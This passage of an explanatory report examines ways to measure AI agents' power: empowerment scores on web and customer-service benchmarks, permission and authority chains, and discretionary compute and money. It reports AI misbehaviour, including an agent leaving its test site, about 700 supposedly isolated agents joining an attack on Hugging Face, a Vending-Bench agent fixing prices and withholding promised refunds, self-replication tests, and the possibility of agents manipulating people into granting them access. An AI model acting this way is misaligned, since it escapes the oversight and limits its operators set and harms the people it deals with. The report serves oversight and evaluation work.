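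The first assumption is the weakest, since real users want a few particular outcomes. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that when goals are unevenly distributed, a state with high empowerment may not help an agent adapt to new goals at all. In environments with continuous states, they show that empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit for new goals is arbitrarily small.

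### Websites and customer service

WebArena is a benchmark that tests agents on working websites modelled on real ones. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of its sites and compared EELMA's scores with discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin (the management pages of an online shop). On Shopping, the shop's customer pages, the relationship was flat.

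Their explanation is that Shopping tasks often require reasoning about prices, so an agent can reach every page it needs and still give the wrong answer. Consistent with this, GPT-4o-mini had the highest success rate of the three OpenAI models on Shopping (15.5%) but the lowest empowerment (0.50 bits, against 0.69 for GPT-4o).

Even on the sites where the correlation is strong, the score reflects speed as well as success. On Reddit, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o (17% versus 14%) but scored lower (0.39 bits versus 0.71). GPT-4o's successful runs averaged about 14 steps, and o3's averaged about 20.

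When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation dropped to 0.39. One probable reason is that bits on different sites aren't comparable. Each of the three OpenAI models scored higher on Shopping than on Shopping Admin, though their rewards were similar. Simpler measures of the variety in an agent's states or actions did worse, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.16.

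They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents call software tools to handle requests. In the airline domain, the scores ranked the models in the same order as reward did. The smallest model scored 0.59 bits, the middle one 0.71 and the largest 0.74. But these models passed between 28% and 34% of 50 tasks, so the best and worst were only about three tasks apart. In the retail domain, the order reversed, with smaller models scoring higher.

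The pooled correlation for τ-bench was 0.71, which doesn't show the reversal. If every airline run had a higher reward and higher empowerment than every retail run, the pooled correlation would be 0.77 even with the retail order completely reversed. Song and colleagues call the τ-bench figures descriptive, and neither pooled figure would be significant at the conventional 5% level, because one is calculated from 16 points and the other from 6. The within-site correlations on WebArena are higher, but each is based on only four models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results also don't show how EELMA would rank the much more capable agents of late 2026.

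### How failure can raise the score

In the retail domain, the smaller models made many calls that were invalid or used tools that didn't exist, and each one produced a somewhat different error message. EELMA scored this as influence over the environment.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the information that an action carries into the next state as the unpredictability of the next state minus the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. Varied error messages make the first term large, while the second is small because each message follows predictably from the faulty call. An agent that picks at random among eight invalid calls, each with its own error message, therefore has an effective empowerment of 3 bits, even though no order or account has changed. A competent agent that always makes the one correct call has an effective empowerment of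 zero.

The evaluator can avoid much of this by choosing better outcome variables. If they replace all the error messages with one state, "nothing changed", the eight invalid calls score zero. Recording the shop's database instead of the tool's replies has the same effect. EELMA's vectors won't reliably group the error messages this way, since messages about different missing tools have different meanings.

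On WebArena's copy of Reddit, Qwen did badly at the tasks, but its empowerment was similar to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 runs it left the test site, usually for the real Reddit, and the unrelated pages it reached there made its results more varied, which raised its empowerment score. Song and colleagues call leaving the site "jailbreaking", but also describe it as confusion between the copy and the original.

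The high score is misleading as evidence that Qwen is good at the tasks. It is important as evidence of what the agent could do, because it shows that the test environment didn't confine its agents. But all four models had a route out, so their maximum empowerment was the same in this respect. Qwen scored higher because it used the route more often.

Low success rates make both problems worse. In the retail domain, the models passed between 3% and 7% of 115 tasks, or about three to eight tasks each. When nearly every run fails, the runs differ mostly in how they fail, and the success rates are too close together to rank the models reliably. An evaluator should therefore check that the agents succeed reasonably often before interpreting their ranking, and should examine what the agents did in the runs that failed.

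### Finding pivotal steps

EELMA can also score a single action, so it can be used to search a long log for the moments when an agent's power changed. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) had already applied a similar idea to a small simulation of a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. It calculated three-step empowerment, and the states that stood out were exactly the subgoals of the task, although the calculation used no information about the task.

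Song and colleagues tested this by changing the Shopping Admin site so that agents started logged out and had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without memory it failed on all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182. For GPT-4o with memory, the average estimated effective empowerment was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True effective empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value comes from the estimation.

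Most of the evidence comes from the passwords. Valid passwords averaged 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112, a statistically significant gap. The gap for usernames wasn't significant, and Song and colleagues suggest this is because a username gives no access without the right password. The logs also contained only 22 invalid usernames, too few for a precise comparison.

These are differences between averages, so we can't use them to work out how many logins an alarm would catch or how often it would go off falsely. The login study also isn't evidence of power-seeking, although Song and colleagues discuss it under that heading. The task required the agent to log in, and the instructions they print for WebArena agents include the address of the password page. The score would be about as high if an agent logged in with a colleague's password that it had no reason to use. A reviewer can therefore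 use the score to choose which steps to read, but must then decide whether the task needed them.

### Uses and blind spots

Action-level measurement works best for comparing models in one fixed environment, where a difference in effective empowerment reflects how each model uses the same opportunities. Song and colleagues recommend using it alongside task success. Their estimates stabilised with about half of the logged runs, and on WebArena the estimation added about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs.

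A low effective empowerment score is poor evidence that an agent is weak. Effective empowerment can't exceed maximum empowerment, and Garg and colleagues warn that it can be far lower. If B approved 99 of every 100 payments regardless of the invoice, its effective empowerment would be 0.08 bits, even though it could refuse any of them and its maximum is 1 bit.

Garg and colleagues try to estimate the maximum from logs by training a new policy to find more varied behaviour than the logs contain. In their tests on simulated robots, the estimate depended heavily on the logs. Empowerment should be high for a robot standing next to a ball, because it can push the ball or walk away. But in one set of logs, nearly every robot near the ball was dribbling it. When Garg and colleagues kept the new policy close to the logged behaviour, the estimate was lowest where the ball was. They also adapted EELMA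 to this kind of data, and it produced a noisy map that showed only the coarser trends. Logs of a deployed agent doing routine work are likely to be at least as repetitive as these robot logs.

Bits also give every distinguishable result the same weight, so A's 10 bits would be the same whether its drafts were shopping lists or contracts. In Song and colleagues' example of salary negotiations, however, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

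Song and colleagues also say that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. This limit affects agent C most, because its score would be 1 bit whether the committee always followed its advice or never read it.

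## Measuring power over software permissions

An agent's permissions are the actions a system lets it take directly. They show much of what the agent could do, even when its logs contain only routine work.

An evaluator can measure power at this level in four steps.

1. List the agent's credentials, tools and roles.
2. Sort the tools by what they do, how general they are, how much is at stake and whether anyone can undo the effects.
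3. Subtract what the task needs.
4. Follow the chain of effects that all the permissions, needed or not, can set in motion through other programs and people.

### Listing credentials, tools and roles

A role is a named bundle of rights that an administrator gives to an account, such as "editor" or "billing manager". The evaluator should record these rights from the systems that enforce them, because the agent's standing instructions can be misleading. An instruction to leave the payroll alone may affect what the agent tends to do, but the agent can still change the payroll if its account has the right to.

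The list should include both credentials and tools, because an agent can often reach the same resource by several routes. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive through a tool made for that purpose, through a web browser if it has the user's login details, or by running code if it has an access token (a key that lets a program use a service). An evaluator who looked only for the Drive tool would miss the other two routes.

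Passwords and keys that the agent could find also belong on the list. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, that knowledge rather than permissions limits access to this kind of data, since anyone who works out your private key has it. So if an agent can read a settings file that contains the database password, the evaluator should count that password among the agent's credentials.

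Approval settings also matter, because an agent can't directly take an action that needs a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The same agent can therefore have different permissions from one session to the next, and a worst-case measurement should assume automatic approval. Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, but an interruption can't stop an action that the agent has already finished.

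### Sorting the tools

The first three properties in this table come from Stein's method for classifying tools. Stein leaves reversibility to future work.

| Property | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | perception, reasoning, action | searching a database; analysing data; sending an email |
| Generality | narrow, general | sending cryptocurrency through one service; controlling a web browser |
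| Stakes | low, medium, high | testing software; building a website; trading on financial markets |
| Reversibility | reversible, irreversible | editing a file that has saved versions; emailing a customer |

Stein measures stakes through occupations. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, includes a survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or money. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100, and Stein gives a tool the score of the occupation it supports, with 50 and 75 as the boundaries between low, medium and high. The method is rough because a tool for processing medical images and a tool for authorising prescriptions could get the same score, and because Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support their less consequential subtasks. An evaluator assessing only one agent can do better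 by asking what the worst result of each tool would be in the systems it connects to.

General-purpose tools are hard to rate. Stein notes that a browser tool can download both the files a user needs and malware. It helps to replace "browser" on the list with the accounts the agent can reach through it, since a browser logged in to the company's bank can be used to make payments.

Two tools can also be riskier together than apart. An agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter instructions planted by an attacker, but it can carry them out only if it has the tools to do so. An agent that can both browse and send email therefore deserves a higher rating than one that can do only one of these.

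Anthropic estimated how often agents do things that nobody can undo by having its model Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls. The calls came from agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

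These figures describe what agents did, so the share of agents that could have taken an irreversible action may be far higher than 0.8%. Anthropic could only examine each call on its own, so it could miss later effects, such as when a harmless-looking file edit causes another program to send an email an hour later. It also couldn't tell real work from tests. When it checked the classifications by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

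### The rise of action tools

Stein's study is the largest attempt so far to sort agent tools in this way. It covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein searched two public sources, the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and kept 19,388 of 73,338 candidate servers. These offered 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

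The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools. Fourteen experts then labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Six experts agreed with it 72% of the time on how general a tool was, which Stein describes as fair agreement.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for controlling browsers and computers accounted for most of the increase, and general-purpose tools as a whole grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein counted 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

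The main limitation is that downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool. Publishing a tool makes a permission available, installing it (with any credentials it needs) gives an agent the permission, and calling it uses the permission. Action tools made up 36% of published tools, but 65% of downloads by the end of the period. These data don't show what share of calls they made up.

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and those exclude privately hosted copies. The calculation also assumes that each installation of a server uses every tool on it once, so a browser server that offers clicking, typing and scrolling as three tools counts three times as much as one that combines them. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. On Smithery, which records use more directly, software and IT tools accounted for about 80% of uses, compared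 with 90% of downloads in the main dataset.

The trend is still a good reason to examine what agents can change as well as what they can read. For a particular deployed agent, the company's own configuration is much better evidence.

### Subtracting what the task needs

Security engineers have long recommended the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. The evaluator can measure how far an agent exceeds this by counting the permissions it doesn't need. If agent A can edit 1,024 drafts but has to edit only 40 of them this month (an invented figure), it has 984 edit permissions it doesn't need.

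The remainder is the power that the company could take away without harming the work, and it may be less than the agent's total power. Agent B needs its permission to approve payments, so its remainder is zero, but it can still approve a fraudulent invoice.

The permissions a program needs for a task depend partly on how it receives the task. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the program two file names. The program must open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no access to any other file. Likewise, an agent that receives file names needs broad access, but it could do the same job with almost none if it received the opened files instead. An evaluator who takes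 the existing design as given may therefore conclude that an agent needs all its permissions when a small design change would make most of them unnecessary.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a related framework for preventing loss of control, meaning that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They focus on a system's surroundings because researchers still understand too little about which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They divide those surroundings into three parts.

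- The deployment context is the use case together with the specific environment. The evaluator decides whether it is high-stakes, as with critical infrastructure or military systems, and whether a failure could spread to other systems.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the environment offers the system. The evaluator asks whether the task needs each one and considers every action it could enable.
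- Permissions are the authorisations to use those affordances. The evaluator restricts them to the minimum and weighs the benefits of reduced human oversight against its risks.

For example, an agent in a hospital's billing office might have an email program (an affordance) and a rule that lets it write only to colleagues (a permission). Moving the agent to a school would change neither, but it would change what a mistaken email could do. The framework accounts for this difference, which a list of rights omits.

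Stix and colleagues argue that limiting access is worthwhile even for a system with good intentions, because an ordinary malfunction could do great damage if the system has enough access. They don't give a numerical estimate of risk, so the framework works as a checklist and can't rank agents by itself. Its most demanding step is to consider every action an affordance could enable, which is realistic for a tool that reads one calendar but not for one that runs arbitrary code.

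They also warn that a future system might manipulate people into giving it more affordances or permissions. If so, the evaluator has to consider what other programs and people might do on the agent's behalf, as well as the agent's current rights.

### Permission and authority

In computer security, authority means every effect that a program can cause, directly or through other programs and people. Miller and Shapiro use two users, Alice and Bob, to explain how authority differs from permission. Alice has permission to read a file of account details, and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission, and neither has broken any rule of the system.

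Agent A can have authority of this kind without anyone intending it. Suppose one of its 1,024 drafts is a price list, and a scheduled job (a program that runs automatically at set times) reads the list every night and copies the prices into an online shop's database. The rights in this invented example look like this.

| Program | Right | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | write | 1,024 drafts, including the price list |
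| Nightly job | read | the price list |
| Nightly job | write | 20,000 product records |

A has no rights over the product records, but it can change what customers pay by editing the price list and waiting until the next morning.

If nobody changes any rights in the meantime, the evaluator can find such chains with a simple search.

1. Start with everything the agent can write to.
2. Add every program that reads any of those things, or that accepts requests from a program already on the list.
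3. Add everything that those programs can write to.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the list stops growing.

For A, the search adds the nightly job and then the 20,000 records, for a total of 21,024 objects. In a real shop, a billing program would probably read the product records too, and the search would continue to customers' accounts.

This number is an upper limit. Miller and Shapiro point out that reasoning from rights alone can reliably rule out an effect, but can otherwise show only that it may be possible. To find out whether it is, the evaluator has to look at what the programs do. If the nightly job copies only prices and rejects any change of more than 10%, A can't change the product names and can move each price only gradually, though eight nightly rises of 10% would more than double it. If the job only counts the words in the price list for a weekly report, A can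 change one number in that report.

A list of an agent's permissions reliably shows what the agent cannot do only if the list is complete and the systems enforce it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Their documented permissions would therefore have understated what they could reach.

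Miller and Shapiro also argue that permission is relative to a frame of reference, the boundary between the system that sets the rules and the programs that run on it, while authority is the same in every frame. If the evaluator treats the nightly job as a program like any other, A has permission to write to 1,024 drafts and authority over the shop's prices. If the evaluator treats the job as part of the system's basic machinery, changing a price becomes one of A's permissions. A can bring about the same things in both descriptions. The number the evaluator reports can still change, because the price list is one object when described as a file and 20,000 objects when described as a list of prices.

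### Why no general method exists

The simple search assumes that everyone's rights stay fixed, but programs create files and accounts and pass rights to one another. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (*Protection in Operating Systems*, 1976) asked whether a computer could always work out which rights might result from such changes.

The model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object. Each cell contains the subject's rights over the object. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a "confer" command might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it. The system is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands could put that right into a cell that didn't have it before.

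Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
2. The machine's current state becomes another right, which belongs to the subject whose cell the machine is reading.
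3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that removes some rights and adds others. If the machine reaches a part of the tape it has never used, the command creates a new subject.
4. The machine reaches its final state exactly when a certain right appears in the table for the first time.

No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every system whether a right will spread.

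The calculation is still possible for many particular systems, as Harrison and colleagues stressed, but Miller and Shapiro say that people often misread this result as meaning it is never possible. It is possible when each command performs a single operation, but such systems are too limited to be realistic, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported an error in the 1976 paper's proof about how hard this case is.) The calculation is also possible if no command can create anything new, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

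Two of the model's assumptions matter for agents. The first is that reliable people won't hand out rights carelessly. The owner of a file can always share it, so the answer to whether a right could spread is usually a trivial "yes". Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting reliable subjects from the table before asking. A company, for example, would delete its administrators. The warning from Stix and colleagues about manipulation is a reason to doubt this assumption when an agent is very persuasive.

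The second assumption is that every remaining program might do anything its rights allow. Miller and Shapiro object that this ignores programs written to restrict access, such as a nightly job that rejects large price changes, and so makes systems look less secure than they are. Their objection is convincing for a short program that the evaluator can read and check, but weaker when the next program in the chain is another language model, because nobody can work out from its code how it will respond to every message.

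### The take-grant model

An evaluator can get fast, exact answers by restricting how rights may spread. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes a model that researchers developed in response to the 1976 result. The model represents a system as a graph whose arrows show who has which rights over what, and only four rules can change the graph.

- Take: if X has the "take" right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has.
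- Grant: if X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- Create: X can create something new and have any rights over it.
- Remove: X can give up its own rights.

A computer can check whether X could ever acquire a given right under these rules, and the time this takes is proportional to the size of the graph. Bishop notes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that this is true even if there's no limit on how many new things the subjects can create. When every point in the graph is an active subject, X can acquire the right if another subject already has it and an unbroken path of take or grant arrows joins the two. Passive objects such as files complicate the conditions, but the check is still fast.

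The direction of the arrows between subjects doesn't matter if they cooperate. Suppose agent N can grant rights to a manager program M but can't take any from it, and M has the right to edit the payroll (an invented case based on one of Snyder's examples).

1. N creates a new folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. N gives M the grant right over the folder.
3. M grants its payroll right to the folder.
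4. N takes the payroll right from the folder.

N can now edit the payroll. An evaluator who checked only whether N could take rights from M would have missed this.

The third step requires M's cooperation. Snyder's method also calculates the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach a given place, which Snyder calls the size of the conspiracy. This number is useful to report because an agent that can acquire payroll rights alone is more worrying than one that needs four other parties to help. Snyder separately defines theft, in which a subject acquires a right that none of its original holders grants to anyone.

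Real systems have more complicated rules than these four. But a doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, extended the model, used it to look for security weaknesses in an existing computer system, and concluded that the extended model is suitable for this purpose.

The basic rules are also limited because they only track rights. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, therefore distinguish de jure transfer, in which a user acquires the right to read something, from de facto transfer, in which the user gets the information without the right. Bishop describes several rules for de facto transfer. Under the "post" rule, if one subject can write to a file and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second, as if the file were a mailbox.

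Agent A and the nightly job are in this situation. No rights pass between them, so a test for the spread of rights would find nothing. The evaluator can tell from the post rule that the job can receive whatever A writes, but not what the job will do with it. To find that out, the evaluator still has to read the job's code or test the job on a copy of the system.

### Scores for agents A, B and C

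The table shows the results for the three agents. All the figures are invented.

| Agent | What it can change directly | Beyond what its task needs | What the chain can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 draft files | 984 files | up to 20,000 product records |
| B | one kind of object, payment requests | nothing | the company's bank account, through the payment system |
| C | nothing | nothing | nothing through software |

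A ranks first by number of objects, B second and C last. B's count depends on the period, however. If each of its 250 payments a year counts as a separate object, B overtakes A after a little over four years, even though it is no more powerful than it was on its first day. It is therefore better to report the kind of object and the rate for agents that handle a steady stream of items.

If the evaluator counts only irreversible actions, B ranks first. The company keeps old versions of its drafts, so anyone can undo A's edits, while a payment may be hard to recover. But A's edits can be fully undone only until the nightly job runs. By the next morning, customers may have bought products at the wrong price, and restoring the draft won't cancel those sales.

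C's score is zero because no program acts on its recommendations. Committee members read them, but a record of software permissions doesn't include those members.

B's score also leaves out the limit on the payments it can approve or refuse. Its entry in the table would be the same whether that limit were $50 or $5 million.

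## Measuring power over compute and money

An agent's permissions don't show how large its payments or computing jobs can be. An evaluator can measure this through the agent's discretionary resources, which are the compute or money it can commit in a stated period without a human's approval. Compute means computing time, usually counted in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip). An agent commits compute when it starts or reserves a job, and it commits money when it pays or promises to pay.

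### The accounts of agents A, B and C

B can approve one payment of up to $5,000 on each of 250 working days a year, so it could commit at most 250 × $5,000 = $1.25 million a year. If the company could recall 60% of that money, it would permanently lose the other 40%, or $0.5 million.

A and C both score zero, because neither can spend money or start computing jobs. This assumes that the company fixes the cost of running them in advance. A could still lose the company money by putting a wrong price in the price list, but that ability is part of its authority. Any effect C has on how the committee spends its $10 million is a question of influence, so it isn't counted here.

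The $1.25 million isn't the only reasonable figure for B. Every number in this table is invented.

| Question about B | Answer |
|---|---|
| What could it commit in one day? | $5,000 |
| What could it commit in a year? | $1.25 million |
| How much of that could the company not recall? | $0.5 million |
| What does it approve in a typical year? | $300,000 |
| What could ten copies commit in a year, each with its own limit? | $12.5 million |
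| What could ten copies commit in a year with a shared limit of $20,000 a day? | $5 million |

The typical year assumes that B's approvals average $1,200 a day. That figure suits a claim about how much money passes through B, but a claim about the worst case needs the ceiling. B can approve only submitted requests, so it would reach the ceiling only if a $5,000 request arrived every day, which could happen if a supplier sent fake invoices.

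B has a flow of money because it can't carry over what it doesn't approve, while an agent with $1.25 million in an account has a stock. Both can commit the same amount over a year, but the agent with the account could spend it all in the first hour. The distinction also matters for compute, since an agent with a quota of 100 GPUs can use 876,000 GPU-hours in a year but can't run an experiment that needs 1,000 GPUs at once.

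A company can sometimes get money back, but nobody can recover compute that an agent has already used, so for compute it is more useful to ask how quickly someone can stop the job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after that. An agent using 1,000 GPUs would have used about 2,800 GPU-hours between the behaviour and the shutdown. The 60% that B's company can recall also depends on speed. If the bank reverses payments only in the first few days and nobody checks B's approvals until December, the company will recover very little.

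The evaluator should also note whose name the account is in and who can freeze it. An agent normally spends from an account that belongs to a company or a user, who can close it. Cryptocurrency is riskier because, if an agent holds the only copy of a wallet's private key, the company or user may have no way to stop a transfer.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether to count one agent or every agent that could act together. Ten copies of B, each within its own limit, could commit ten times as much as one, unless they share a limit. Separate budgets are poor evidence that agents will act separately, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The group's total is the safer figure for a worst case, and it has to include the separate budgets of any sub-agents the agents can start.

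### Apollo Research's proposal

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose measuring discretionary compute inside the companies that build the most advanced models. They use "handoff" to mean the process in which these companies delegate AI research and development to their own agents, including decisions about what to study and release. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a reporting standard that would show how far the handoff has gone.

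One measure in the proposed standard is the set of resources that agents, "alone or in groups able to coordinate", can use to pursue their own research without human authorisation. As a proxy, Pistillo and colleagues suggest reporting the compute that agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, and their access to training runs and to the tests that evaluate models. They would plot these resources against how autonomously the agents work, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. They expect the most severe risks where both are high.

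They give two main reasons. With more resources, agents can run more and larger experiments and start more sub-agents without anyone's approval. Compute also limits how fast AI research can go. They cite the AI researcher Noam Brown's estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than is being made today.

Their comparison of two agents shows why they want both axes. One agent is assigned to make code run faster on AI chips and decides only how to do that. The other is an automated researcher that can design new kinds of models and work on the behaviour of its successors. It could affect how its successors are trained and tested, and with enough compute it might develop and deploy them itself.

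The argument that discretionary compute affects how much harm agents could do is convincing, because an agent can't train a large model with little compute. The claim that it also affects the likelihood of harm rests on reasoning about possible threats, since nobody has compared accident rates at companies that give their agents different amounts of compute.

The proposal also doesn't specify a unit, a period, or whether a company should report what its agents could allocate or what they did allocate. If two companies' agents could allocate the same amount of compute and had allocated 2% of it, one company could report a figure 50 times smaller than the other.

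"Without human approval" is also hard to apply. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that people may approve requests perfunctorily or grant exceptions easily. If a manager approves every request, the agent's real limit is the manager's budget. Pistillo and colleagues suggest submitting deliberately flawed proposals for the decisions that a company reserves for humans, and counting how many the approvers reject. A company could test compute approvals the same way by mixing a few deliberately wasteful requests in with the real ones.

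### What companies disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how their agents use compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes compute allocation one of three measures for tracking AI development, along with the share of research that AI does and how well people oversee agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

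Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. It adds that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. The percentages divide compute by purpose and don't measure how much of it the agents committed on their own decision.

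OpenAI's figures measure the cost of running agents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives daily figures for October of $2,400 for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

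These amounts are large, but four features make them a poor measure of discretionary resources.

- They are averages of actual use, so they say nothing about the ceiling.
- They are per researcher, and one researcher may run many agents.
- They use the prices OpenAI charges its customers, which may differ from what the computing costs OpenAI.
- They cover the computing that runs the agents, not the experiments that the agents start. Apollo's measure is about the experiments.

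Agents at OpenAI start some experiments. OpenAI estimates that they succeed on their own in 35% of tasks that involve launching a training run, compared with 79% of tasks that involve monitoring one. These percentages don't reflect the size of the runs or whether a person had to approve them.

Agents may also use much less compute than they could. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An agent that worked through that time could use up to about five times as much compute with the same permissions, so use could rise quickly if a company stopped requiring people to reply.

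Outsiders have had little success in checking such figures. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it dropped a planned check of the compute devoted to safety. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the published version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

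Chan and colleagues explain that companies may hold back because a breakdown of compute would reveal to competitors how much a company has and how productively it uses it, and a list of what agents may do without approval could expose security weaknesses. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments or industry-wide totals. Companies already have the data, since they track compute closely to control costs and plan large training runs, and those that use agents have to decide what the agents may do. To work out discretionary compute, someone would have to combine the two records to find which agents can start each type of job without approval and how many GPU-hours that job can use.

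### Tests of obtaining and managing resources

An agent's ceiling covers the resources that somebody has given it, but the agent may be able to obtain more. The best evidence on this comes from tests of self-replication, such as RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a protected system, starting the copy on another computer, and keeping it running.

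The institute tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass rate above 50% in 15 families, but in only 9 on the hardest version of each. Models could rent computers from cloud providers. They struggled with the identity checks that financial firms carry out on new customers, so in practice they were also limited by whose name an account is in. The institute later reported that the success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

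A pass rate of 60% on separate tasks doesn't mean that an agent would replicate itself 60% of the time. If it had one attempt at each of four stages and a 60% chance of passing each, it would succeed 13% of the time. Real agents can try again, and an agent that is good at one stage is probably good at the others, so the true figure could be much higher than 13%. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025, and the identity checks may no longer hold them back as much.

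Other trials give an agent a budget and record what it does with the money. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets prices for a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once. The model lost money in its worst run, ending with $476. A later version simulates a full year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on it. The two versions differ, so the higher average isn't a clean measure of progress.

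These results show that an agent's money can grow. An evaluator who recorded $500 as the agent's discretionary resources would be wrong by a factor of 16 by the end of the simulated year. If an agent can reinvest its earnings, it is better to limit its account balance or weekly spending than its original grant.

Opus 4.6 also agreed prices with competing machines and failed to pay refunds it had promised. It was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so this is weak evidence about how it would behave under ordinary instructions. But it does show that an agent with a modest budget can affect people whose money it doesn't control.

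Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real money in Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into discounts. In a second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop's weekly losses mostly stopped.

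The shop's losses came partly from discounts and free goods. A limit on payments wouldn't have prevented these, because neither required the agent to make a payment. An evaluator who measures only outgoing payments will therefore miss some of the commitments an agent can make, such as prices, refunds, credit notes and promises to deliver.

The trials mostly measure skill. Two agents that each start with $500 have the same initial discretionary resources, however well they trade. Skill affects what they have later and what they achieve with it, so an evaluator should report the ceiling separately from the trial results.

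### Spending limits in agent payment systems

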